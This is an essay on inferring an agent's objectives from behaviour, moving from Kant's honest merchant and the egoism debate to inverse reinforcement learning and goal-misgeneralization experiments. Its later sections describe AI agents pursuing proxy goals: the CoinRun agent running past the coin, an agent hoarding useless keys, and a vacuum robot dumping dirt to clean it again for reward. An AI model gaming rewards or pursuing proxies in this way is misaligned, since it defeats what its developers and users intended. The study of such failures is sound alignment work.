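# Inferring an agent's objectives from its behaviour

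## What an action is for and where it came from

Inferring an agent's objectives means using its behaviour to work out what it is trying to achieve, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a machine. Philosophers have long asked whether good deeds come from good motives. Economists use consumers' purchases to estimate what they want. In artificial intelligence, some researchers build systems that learn people's wishes by watching them, while others try to find out what an AI system is pursuing. The inference is difficult in every case because the same behaviour can serve quite different aims.

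Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same fixed price. The merchant serves his customers honestly, but Kant says this isn't enough to show an honest motive, because in a busy trade the merchant's own advantage requires the same conduct. Kant then attributes the conduct to self-interest, but the prices alone can't show that either, since a merchant motivated by honesty would have charged the same.

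Velleman, in *Reading Kant's Groundwork* (2012), retells the story with two shopkeepers, and with change instead of prices. The commercial shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The honest one would rather shortchange people and holds back only because it is wrong. On an ordinary day, when the customers are regulars who count their coins and gossip with the neighbours, both give the right change every time. An observer could not tell which of the two was behind the till, however long they watched.

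### Source and objective

The question of why a shopkeeper gives correct change can be about the source of his motive or about his objective. The source is whatever produced the motive, such as his temperament, his upbringing, evolution or, for a machine, its training. The objective is the state of affairs he is trying to bring about. We can know the source without knowing the objective. If his mother was strict about money, he may have grown up to care about fair dealing, or he may have learned from her that cheats go out of business. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used this distinction to argue against the view that everyone is ultimately selfish.

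Objectives also come in chains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (2025) gives the example of a person who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, because the person has it only as a means to something else. Such a chain must end in an ultimate desire, a desire for something for its own sake, because otherwise it would run in a circle or go back forever.

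The commercial shopkeeper's desire to give correct change is instrumental. It depends on a belief that shortchanged customers do not come back and a desire for their money (which may itself be a means to a bigger house). Without that belief, the desire to give correct change should disappear too. The honest shopkeeper's desire to deal honestly is ultimate, so it does not depend on any belief about customer loyalty. Kant would have objected to the word "desire" here, because he opposes duty to inclination, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a desire to do one's moral duty among possible ultimate desires.

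People do not always know, or admit, the ultimate goal of their actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* repeats a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln answered that he had done it for his own peace of mind, which would make the rescue a means to his own comfort.

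The standard definition of altruism considers only what a desire is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2019 proposal by Piccinini and Schulz to also consider how the desire arose, whether from an innate disposition, from learning or from reasoning about means. If a shopkeeper's parents rewarded him until he cared about his customers for their own sake, Piccinini and Schulz would still call his desire altruistic, but they would label it "non-classical" because its history includes some egoism. Their scheme has two dimensions because a desire's source and its objective can vary separately.

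### Transient and permanent underdetermination

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. This sort of underdetermination is transient, because further evidence, such as a look in the shopping bag, would resolve it.

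The ambiguity is permanent when no possible evidence could resolve it. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so nobody inside it could ever detect the difference.

The two shopkeepers are a transient case. Their motives predict the same behaviour towards regulars but different behaviour towards, say, a tourist who cannot tell the local coins apart and whose train leaves in an hour. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, so the odds of honest to commercial are 1 to 1. After each sale, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the odds, multiplying them by the probability of what happened under the honest motive divided by its probability under the commercial motive. With a regular customer, both motives predict correct change with the same probability, perhaps 0.99, so the ratio is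 1 and the odds are still 1 to 1 after a thousand such sales.

The tourist gets correct change with probability 0.9 under the honest motive, because honest people sometimes miscount, and with probability 0.1 under the commercial motive, because cheats sometimes don't bother to cheat. If she gets the right change, the odds move from even to 9 to 1 in favour of honesty. If she gets too little, they move to 1 to 9.

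The thousand sales are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the shopkeeper cheats at random half the time, since such a shopkeeper would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through even ten sales without a theft. But they don't help an observer choose between two motives that predicted them equally well. Where underdetermination is permanent, every possible test has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the observer's odds never change.

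The figure of 0.1 depends on an assumption about what the commercial shopkeeper believes. If he takes the tourist for an inspector, he will give correct change, as an honest man would. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis in physics yields predictions only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. Similarly, a stubborn defender of the commercial motive can always explain the correct change by a belief about inspectors. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that a hypothesis one *can* keep is not always one it is reasonable to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that reply too quick as an answer to W. V. O. Quine, who held that the standards of reasonableness are themselves open to revision. But it seems good enough for shopkeepers, because the theory that they take every tourist for an inspector is a poor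 one.

Kant held that experience can never show with complete certainty that a dutiful act rested on moral grounds alone, because a hidden impulse of self-love might have caused it. He was right about certainty, since no number of tourists would reduce the probability of a commercial motive to zero. But a second, independent tourist would raise the odds to 81 to 1, which is much better than the notebook can do. Evidence could also bear on whether Lincoln helped the piglets for his own peace of mind, if we knew what he would have done with an easier way to forget them.

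### The shop as a Markov decision process

Economists and computer scientists share a vocabulary for such problems, which Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, and an *action*, a, is something the agent can do in it. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The *reward function*, R(s, a), is a numerical score that represents what the agent wants. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay (Rawat and Rust write β). Together these make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything from the past that still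 matters, such as a reputation, has to be part of the state.

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes each action a in each state s. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximizes this value.

The shop has two states, trusted and shunned. Each day while the town trusts him, the shopkeeper gives either correct change or short change. Correct change keeps him trusted, but short change gets him shunned permanently from the next day, and a shunned shop earns nothing. The commercial shopkeeper's reward is the day's takings, which are 10 with correct change and 14 with short change. The honest shopkeeper's reward is 1 for a day of correct change and 0 for any other day. With γ at 0.9, takings of 10 a day are worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while cheating brings in 14 once and nothing afterwards.

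If the shop moves to a railway station, where every customer is a stranger and word of cheating never spreads, only the transitions change. The shop now stays trusted whatever the shopkeeper does.

| Place | Reward function | Value of always giving correct change | Value of always giving short change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Commercial | 100 | 14 |
| Town | Honest | 10 | 0 |
| Station | Commercial | 100 | 140 |
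| Station | Honest | 10 | 0 |

In town, both reward functions make correct change the optimal policy. At the station they part. (Patience matters as well. A commercial shopkeeper with γ at 0.2 values honest trade at only 12.5 and would cheat even in town.)

Some underdetermination is permanent here too. If we add 5 to the commercial shopkeeper's reward for every day, including shunned days, the value of every policy rises by 50, in town, at the station or anywhere else. The ranking of policies stays the same, so no behaviour could reveal the extra 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one task from those that do so in every task. They regard any difference between reward functions that doesn't affect behaviour in any task as a matter of representation, with no real consequence. That seems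 right for the extra 5, which would never change what the shopkeeper chooses.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, reverses this. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The observations may be a whole policy or only some recorded sequences of states and actions. A researcher applying IRL to a shopkeeper giving change would typically know the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and would try to recover the reward function behind the shopkeeper's behaviour, although many reward functions usually fit. IRL needs some assumption about how the agent chooses, such as the optimality assumed in that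 description. Imitation learning doesn't need one because it only copies the policy.

### What the objective adds

One reason the shopkeeper's motive matters even to a customer who only ever buys in town is that the shop may move. Kant calls right conduct without the moral motive "contingent and precarious", because other motives produce lawful actions now and then and unlawful ones more often. The station example supports this, except for the "more often", which is Kant's guess. Ng and Russell make a similar claim about machines when they call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a learner whose world contains states that the original agent never faced. A learned reward function is still a useful basis for acting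 in those states, but a copied policy doesn't cover them.

Rawat and Rust describe an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners want from how they buy and trade cars under the high tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These simulated results are only as good as the estimated preferences behind them, but a record of purchases alone could not have produced them.

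Trust is a more disputed case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes it from mere reliance. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner, but it does not betray her. Annette Baier explains the difference by saying that trusting people means counting on their goodwill, and by that standard the commercial shopkeeper is only reliable. For Russell Hardin, trustworthy people take others' interests into their own because they want the relationship to continue, which fairly describes a shopkeeper with regular customers. *Trust* offers a counterexample to Hardin's account, an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that he can go on having sexual daydreams about them. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Baier's view also has a problem, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. Even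 someone who cares only about the risk of being let down has to ask how long the shopkeeper's motive will last, which depends on what he is after.

Motive matters to blame even when there is nothing left to predict. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* discusses P. F. Strawson's example of someone treading on another person's hand. It may hurt as much when done by accident, while trying to help, as when done out of contempt, but the contempt arouses a resentment that the accident does not. Similarly, a customer who finds herself a coin short will want to know whether the shopkeeper miscounted or stole it, even though her loss is the same either way.

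Acting on someone's behalf requires the most knowledge. A stand-in who minds a shop for a week can copy the owner's habit of giving correct change, but that habit is no guide when a supplier delivers an extra crate and forgets to bill for it. Amin and colleagues build their theory around this problem. In their theory, a person has lasting concerns that apply to every task, such as health, money and moral principles, as well as a goal specific to each task. A self-driving car given only the task-specific goal might park accurately but box in the cars on either side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a helpful system has to align its values with those of the people around it. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, which can collect a high reward by repeatedly dumping the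 dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

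## The argument that a motive's source does not settle its objective

Psychological egoism is the view that people ultimately desire only their own good. An egoist can agree that a father wants his daughter to be happy, so long as he wants it as a means to some benefit of his own, such as a quiet house. The standard reply is Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism*, a 1958 essay that he later put in a textbook. Feinberg stresses that egoists think human nature makes any other ultimate desire impossible, which is a much stronger claim than the one hardly anyone would deny, that people usually put themselves first.

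Few major philosophers have accepted egoism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts only Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham as reasonably clear cases, and says that neither gave much of an argument for it. But egoism is common outside philosophy, and economists and psychologists have often made it a background assumption. Bentham's version is hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Most of the arguments for and against egoism concern hedonism.

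### Whose motive it is

One argument for egoism needs no evidence. A person who acts voluntarily acts on her own motives, so she is always pursuing her own ends. She is therefore always pursuing something for herself, which is what it means to be selfish.

Feinberg replies that the egoist starts from a tautology, that every voluntary action comes from the agent's own motives. An action that came from elsewhere wouldn't be her voluntary action, so the statement is true whatever people want, and we can't learn from it what they want. The egoist needs to show that a *selfish* motive prompts every voluntary action. That is a factual claim, and no tautology entails a factual claim. The egoist's mistake is to infer that because all the ends an agent pursues are "her own ends", they all benefit her.

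Velleman's commercial shopkeeper acts on his own desire for money, and the honest one acts on his own desire to deal honestly. The tautology that people act on their own motives is equally true of both, so it can't show that the honest shopkeeper is secretly a commercial one. Feinberg argues that egoists confuse the origin of an action with its purpose. The motive behind a voluntary action is always the agent's own, and whether it is selfish depends on its aim.

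*The Truth in Psychological Egoism* (LaFollette, 1988) distinguishes an interest that a self has from an interest *in* oneself. Calling an interest someone's own only identifies who has it. LaFollette remarks that Gandhi and Idi Amin both acted on their own interests, and that an egoist who points this out has not explained why those interests were so different.

Joseph Butler gave this reply more than two centuries before Feinberg's essay, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He granted that love of one's neighbour is as much one's own affection as self-love is, and that the pleasure of gratifying it is one's own. But if that were enough to make it self-love, no creature could act from anything else. People do not talk this way, he says, and if they did, they would need new words for the obvious difference between a man who coolly works out what will be to his advantage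 and one who rushes into certain ruin to help a friend or take revenge. Butler included revenge because he thought hatred was no more self-interested than love.

Butler's own statement of the truism was that no one can act except from a desire, choice or preference "of his own". Henry Sidgwick quotes it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). John Stuart Mill thought it too obvious to dispute that people desire a thing only so far as the idea of it is pleasant, and Sidgwick finds it curious that Butler treated the exact opposite as a necessary truth.

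An egoist can make egoism true by defining self-interest as getting whatever one wants. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) shows that, by this definition, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the others is as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself, since each does what he most wants to do. Egoists meant to make a claim about people that observation could refute, and no observation could refute egoism defined this way.

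### Philosophical egoism

Feinberg saw no reason to question the modest view that every action springs from one of the agent's own desires. Martin Hollis named this view "philosophical egoism". It is compatible with any amount of kindness, since a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others also acts on his own desire that they live.

Schmid (2010), in *Philosophical Egoism*, questions whether the desire behind an action must be the agent's own. In his main example, the economist Herbert Gintis was standing with his suitcases outside a conference building in Chicago, unable to find the button that opened the door. A passer-by pressed it for him and left without waiting for thanks. Schmid thinks that if someone had asked her why, she would have said "because he couldn't find it", and would not have mentioned any desire to be helpful. On his account, the *intention* to press the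 button was hers, as it must be if the action was hers, but the *desire* behind it was Gintis's. Empathy made her aware of his desire, much as people are aware of their own, and she acted on it directly.

An obvious objection is that the helper was only giving her justification, and left out her own desire because it went without saying. Schmid therefore adds a colleague who stands nearer the button, sees the problem and does nothing. The colleague had the same justification, so asking why the helper pressed the button when her colleague didn't must be asking about motive. Schmid finds it just as natural for her to answer that Gintis wanted to get in and her colleague didn't bother. This is not very convincing, because the colleague also knew that Gintis wanted to get in, so whatever made the difference has to be something about the helper. Schmid would call it an empathic impulse and others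 would call it a desire to help, and it is hard to see what observation would decide between them. He admits that he is relying on intuitions about ordinary speech. If he is right, though, the egoist's argument is weaker than Feinberg supposed, because even the premise that people always act on their own desires is false unless "desire" just means intention.

### The pleasure that follows success

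A second argument for egoism begins with the observation that people are usually pleased when they get what they want. Egoists infer that people wanted the pleasure all along and pursued everything else as a means to it.

Feinberg doubts that getting what one wants always brings pleasure, since it often brings none, or even "the bitter taste of ashes". But his main point is that even if it always did, it wouldn't follow that people act for the sake of the pleasure. He borrows an example from William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890). An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but nobody concludes that it makes the voyage in order to burn coal.

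The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same ship to make a slightly different point. Burning coal also drives the ship, so it is a *cause* of the voyage, but it is still not the purpose. The example therefore counts against inferring an action's purpose from what regularly accompanies it or from what produced it.

LaFollette adds a way to tell a purpose from a by-product. A woman cooks a special dinner for her husband and enjoys his pleasure in it. Her enjoyment is the same whether she cooked for his sake or for her own satisfaction, but the two motives would lead her to act differently in other circumstances. If she cooked for his sake, she would have cooked even if she knew she would get nothing out of it. If she cooked for her own satisfaction, she would gladly skip the cooking whenever she could get that satisfaction another way. Psychologists have built laboratory tests of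 altruism on this kind of difference.

Feinberg then argues that the pleasure is evidence against egoism. He uses the story of Lincoln, who said that he had pulled the piglets out of the mud for his own peace of mind. Feinberg asks why the rescue would have given Lincoln peace of mind if he cared nothing for the pigs. The relief makes sense only if he already wanted them to be safe, so Feinberg calls the pleasure "rather conclusive proof" that the act wasn't selfish.

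Butler also argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Pleasure comes from getting what one has an appetite for, so there must be appetites for things other than pleasure. Many philosophers have thought that this argument refutes hedonism. C. D. Broad wrote that Butler had killed the theory so thoroughly that he sometimes seems to be flogging dead horses.

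### Wanting the food for the sake of the pleasure

Sober (1992) argues that Butler's argument does not refute hedonism. Butler's premises concern *what* people want, whereas hedonism is a theory of *why* they want it. His argument shows at most that a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating. A hedonist can accept that and add an earlier desire for pleasure. People want pleasure and believe that food will give it to them, so they want food, eat it, and feel pleasure. This sequence includes every step that Butler requires, but the desire for food is instrumental.

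Lincoln's case has the same gap. Suppose he had learned that the sound of an animal in distress would bother him for hours and that helping it made the feeling stop. He could then have wanted the piglets out of the mud purely to stop the feeling. Feinberg would ask why the sound bothered him, but a person can be bothered by an animal's distress without having an ultimate desire for its welfare. Someone who can't bear the noise of a car alarm wants it to stop, and need not care about the car. So the story doesn't prove that Lincoln's motive was unselfish, or that it was selfish.

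*Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) examines two attempts to rescue the argument, one of them by the eighteenth-century Scottish judge and philosopher Lord Kames. Kames reasoned that if a good deed pleases me only because I wanted to do it, then I can't expect the pleasure until I already have the desire, so the expectation can't be what gave me the desire. Tilley answers that the pleasure may depend on the desire even if the expectation of pleasure does not. Someone who has no desire to go sailing may expect to enjoy it because a friend she trusts says she will, or because it resembles other things she has enjoyed. That expectation can then produce the desire, as the hedonist requires.

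On the other reading, Butler was attacking people who think that every desire is a desire for pleasure, so that a man who says he wants a watch really wants the pleasure of owning one. Butler's premise does contradict this view, but only because it assumes what his opponents deny. When he speaks of an appetite for food, they will take him to mean an appetite for the pleasure of food. His argument may persuade neutral listeners, but it gives committed opponents no reason to change their minds.

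Feinberg has two further arguments against hedonism. In the first, he imagines a man called Jones who cares nothing for knowledge, nature, art, sport or other people, and whose one desire is to be happy. Feinberg says Jones will be miserable, because happiness comes from pursuing other things for their own sake. Since some people are happy, some people must pursue things in this way. It seems right that Jones needs to want something besides happiness, but whether he could be happy wanting it only as a means is an empirical question, and Feinberg offers only an imagined case. His second argument is that a desire for nothing but satisfaction is empty, because satisfaction has to be the satisfaction of some desire, and if that desire is again for satisfaction, the explanation never ends. A hedonist who allows instrumental desires for food and fame seems to have an answer to this too, since satisfaction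 can be the satisfaction of those desires.

Tilley does find a use for Butler's premise. Many people are drawn to hedonism as the best explanation of why getting what we want so often pleases us, rather than as something they can deduce. On their view, we want only pleasure for its own sake and are good at guessing what will provide it. But if Butler is right that some pleasures occur *because* a desire has been fulfilled, then the fulfilment explains them, whatever lay behind the desire. Lincoln would be about equally likely to feel content whether he ultimately wanted the piglets to be safe or wanted peace of mind for himself, so his contentment barely changes the observer's odds. This is much less than the refutation Butler's admirers claimed, but it is enough to defeat the pleasure argument for egoism.

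### LaFollette's truth in egoism

LaFollette rejects egoism as a theory of motives but thinks philosophers have been too eager to dismiss it. He argues that it contains some truth, because people keep up an activity only if it has the effect of satisfying what they see as their self-interest. On this view, a woman may help others for their sake, and self-interest needn't be her strongest motive or a motive at all, but she will eventually stop if helping never rewards her in any way.

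LaFollette's example is a meat-eater who becomes convinced that she ought to be a vegetarian. At first she acts from duty and against her tastes. If all goes well, within a few months the new diet becomes a habit and she likes it. If it never becomes satisfying, LaFollette predicts that she will give it up and then either feel guilty or persuade herself that the arguments for vegetarianism were bad.

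He claims only that this is plausible, and people who nurse a relative through years of misery seem hard to reconcile with it. Insisting that they must be getting *something* out of it would repeat the egoist's mistake of making the theory impossible to disprove. The claim is believable enough as a generalization with exceptions.

The argument also complicates a possible test of egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that egoists could in principle support their view by showing that desires for other things do not last long once they stop serving the agent's welfare, but adds that no one has produced such evidence. If LaFollette is right, an ultimate desire could also fade for lack of reward, so its fading wouldn't prove that it had been instrumental. How it fades might be more informative. The commercial shopkeeper should lose interest in giving correct change as soon as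 he learns that his customers will come back regardless, whereas the vegetarian's desire would weaken slowly, with no change in her beliefs about what the diet would bring her.

### Self-deception

Feinberg takes one argument for egoism more seriously. People often deceive themselves about their motives. A donor who thinks he is being generous may want gratitude, and someone who makes a sacrifice may want to think well of herself. Perhaps, then, we are wrong every time we seem to find an unselfish motive. Feinberg calls this argument "not fallacious, but inconclusive", because moving from *often* to *always* would take a great deal of empirical evidence, which he thought nobody had.

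The soldier on the grenade shows how hard it is to rule the suspicion out. Perhaps he believed that he could not live with the guilt if he held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this could be true of some soldiers but sees no reason to think it true of all of them, and notes that guilt may itself presuppose a desire to do what is right. Sober could answer the point about guilt as he answered Butler. Asking people about their own motives does not help much either. Francis Hutcheson, another eighteenth-century opponent of egoism, appealed to the honest farmer who says he loves his children without any thought of benefit to himself. The farmer may be right, but his word cannot settle the matter, because the dispute is over whether people misread their own motives.

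### Reward and punishment

The remaining argument for egoism is that parents teach children to behave well by rewarding and punishing them, so good behaviour must always be a way of getting rewards and avoiding punishments. Part of this is empirically doubtful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Warneken and Tomasello (2007), who found that children as young as 14 months will spontaneously help a person who seems to need it, which is early to have learned that helping is rewarded. An egoist could reply that children are born believing that helping is rewarded, though that is a complex belief to attribute to a baby.

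Suppose the egoist is right that infants begin with desires only for their own welfare. They learn that doing their duty brings rewards, and eventually they want to do their duty for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that egoism would still be false, because these people would ultimately want something besides their own welfare. Similarly, the soldier's desire is to save the others, even if he acquired it only because saving others was once good for him.

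Feinberg thought that reward and punishment were probably indispensable in raising children. He worried about a child who concludes that they are the *only* reasons to behave. Such a child has no reason to hold back when he is sure that nobody will find out, and Feinberg thought he would not grow up to be wholly trustworthy. In his view, moral education succeeds when it produces people who do the right thing simply because it is right. So reward and punishment can produce either kind of person, as the shopkeeper's strict mother could.

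Feinberg's distinction shows that the inference from a motive's source to its objective is invalid, but it doesn't show that anyone is altruistic. Even refuting egoism wouldn't show that. Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in the cathedral, and who might provide for it in his will. He would be a counterexample to egoism but not evidence for altruism, because his desire has nothing to do with anybody's welfare.

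A motive's source can still be evidence about its objective, whether that source is evolution, training or upbringing. Inferring the objective from the source can be reasonable even though it isn't logically valid. If a shop owner learns that her new cashier grew up in a house where the only rule about money was not to get caught, she has some reason to count the till more often, even though he may have come to care about honesty.

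## What evolution and training history show about objectives

People exist because their ancestors reproduced, but few people want above all else to leave as many descendants as possible. Someone who inferred human objectives directly from evolution would get most of them wrong. Evolution is still some evidence about what people want, because it partly explains why they want food, company and healthy children. An AI system's training is similar evidence about its objectives, and its developers usually know that history far better than anyone knows a species' evolution.

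### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had left for the south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air arrived that day. Evolution also played a part, because warblers live on insects and any that stayed for the winter would have starved and left no offspring. Mayr called the day length and the cold air *proximate* causes, because they acted on the bird during its own life. He called the evolutionary history an *ultimate* cause, and a full explanation needs both kinds.

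"Ultimate" means something different here than it does in "ultimate desire". An ultimate desire moves a person to act today, so it is a proximate cause in Mayr's sense.

*Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "altruism". Behaviour is *evolutionarily* altruistic if it lowers the organism's own inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes in later generations) and raises another's. It is *psychologically* altruistic if it comes from an ultimate desire for another's welfare. Neither implies the other, since a plant can be evolutionarily altruistic without having a mind, and a mother who loves her child for its own sake is psychologically altruistic even though looking after the child spreads her genes.

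John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. A taste for sugar spread because sweet foods supplied energy, and people who have inherited it now enjoy sweet drinks that contain no calories. For most of human history, a desire for sweet things and a desire for calories would have led people to the same fruit. Artificial sweetener, like the shop's move to the railway station, makes the two desires lead to different choices. Feinberg's distinction between a motive's origin and its aim therefore applies to motives produced by evolution as well as to those produced by a strict upbringing.

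### Selection for parental care

Sober defended hedonism against Butler's argument, but he has also argued that hedonism is probably false. In *Unto Others* (1998), he and the biologist David Sloan Wilson claimed that natural selection is unlikely to have given people purely egoistic motives. They used the example of parental care. Human children need help for many years, so selection almost certainly helped shape whatever makes parents provide it.

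Sober and Wilson compare three designs for a parent. An altruistic parent cares about the child's welfare as an end in itself. A hedonistic parent cares only about pleasure and pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. A pluralistic parent has both motives. All three would feed a hungry child.

Sober and Wilson then ask which design selection would favour, using three criteria. *Availability* is whether the design existed in some ancestral population, since selection can spread only what is already there. *Reliability* is how dependably the design gets children looked after. *Energetic efficiency* is how little energy the body needs to build and run it. They see no reason to think that altruism was less available or less efficient than hedonism, so they base their argument on reliability. Their treatment of availability is rather thin, because nobody knows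 what motives the earliest human parents had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* mentions a later argument by Schulz that efficiency could favour altruism too.

Sober and Wilson argue that an altruistic parent would be more reliable than a hedonistic one because hedonism needs an extra link, from believing that the child is in trouble to feeling bad about it, and this link will sometimes fail. Hedonism also requires that seeing one's children thrive please a parent more than chocolate ice cream or a head massage, which may take some "tricky engineering". Even if hedonism works fairly well, they say, a parent with both hedonistic and altruistic motives has a backup, like the spare systems on a space shuttle.

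Stich finds these three arguments unconvincing. Fear also depends on a link from belief to feeling. Selection could in theory have given animals an ultimate desire to take precautions instead of fear, but it produced fear, and made the fear of a tiger much stronger than the fear of stubbing a toe. Selection would also have to shape an altruistic parent carefully, because her concern for the child must usually outweigh her other ultimate desires. Backups use resources, and people survive without a second heart or liver.

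Sober and Wilson's remaining argument is better. Suppose a hedonistic parent helps her child and feels no better for it. If she can learn from experience, she should become less inclined to help next time, because instrumental desires tend to fade when acting on them no longer brings the desired result. She helps because she believes she will suffer later if she doesn't, so any evidence against that belief, even misleading evidence, could leave the child without her help. An altruistic parent doesn't need this belief to be motivated to help. Stich calls the argument powerful and original.

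### Beliefs that evidence cannot remove

Stich answers that the hedonist's link could be what he calls a *sub-doxastic* state instead of an ordinary belief. Psychologists and linguists have proposed such states, which work like beliefs in some kinds of reasoning but hardly respond to a person's other beliefs, whereas an ordinary belief can change in response to almost any of them. If Noam Chomsky is right, speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't state, and they keep following them even if their ideas about those rules are completely mistaken. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke argue that infants' innate assumptions about physical objects survive in adults who have learned better physics.

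Perhaps selection fixed the connection between helping and feeling better in the same way. The parent would then want to help her child only as a means to avoiding pain, but she would keep wanting to help even when helping didn't relieve her pain. Her instrumental desire would be as dependable as an ultimate one, so selection for reliable care could not favour altruism over hedonism. Sober and Wilson said that such a desire would last only if the organism were trapped in an unalterable illusion, but Stich replies that some illusions increase fitness.

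His reply works better for some illusions than for others. Suppose the fixed state is "if I help my child, this bad feeling will stop". A parent in that state could still discover that a strong drink also stops the feeling, with less trouble. A drink wouldn't give an altruistic parent what they want, so selection for reliable care would still favour altruism. But altruism loses this advantage if the fixed state is "unless I do what is most helpful for my child, I will feel bad", because the parent wouldn't expect a drink to prevent the feeling. We don't know which of these states, if any, human parents have.

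Stich thinks the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are hedonists. In a later paper, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, he adds that even if some or all human groups contain psychological altruists, their altruism may have no purely evolutionary explanation.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Researchers can choose an artificial agent's training history and then observe the result. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares its results with human evolution, which produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

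Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts each level at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the training algorithm adjusted the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorize a route. But in every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

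When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that forgot how to jump would also score badly, but its failure wouldn't suggest that it had a different goal.

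Because the reward depended only on what the agent did, it did not make the agent pursue the coin. An agent heading for the coin and an agent heading right would have collected the same rewards on the same training levels, so the reward never favoured one aim over the other. The agent presumably learned to go right because that is easier for such a network to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it *goal-environment ambiguity* when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour elsewhere.

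The agent seemed to have learned to go right, but it might have been heading for the wall at the end. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. A second part of the network, trained to estimate how much reward was coming, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. The coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The same training had therefore left the part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward with different proxies for the coin.

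Small changes to the training history changed the agent's behaviour. When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each training level produced an agent that could find them anywhere.

A player running right will often bump into the coin, though the result is sometimes described as if the agent never got it. When *CoinRun* (2023) reran the experiment with 100,000 training levels, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An observer who saw it collect the coin in more than half the levels might easily have concluded that it wanted the coin.

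Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to Feinberg's child, who starts by behaving well for the rewards. Their agent received a reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys as a means to its reward, and it kept pursuing them when extra keys no longer brought more reward.

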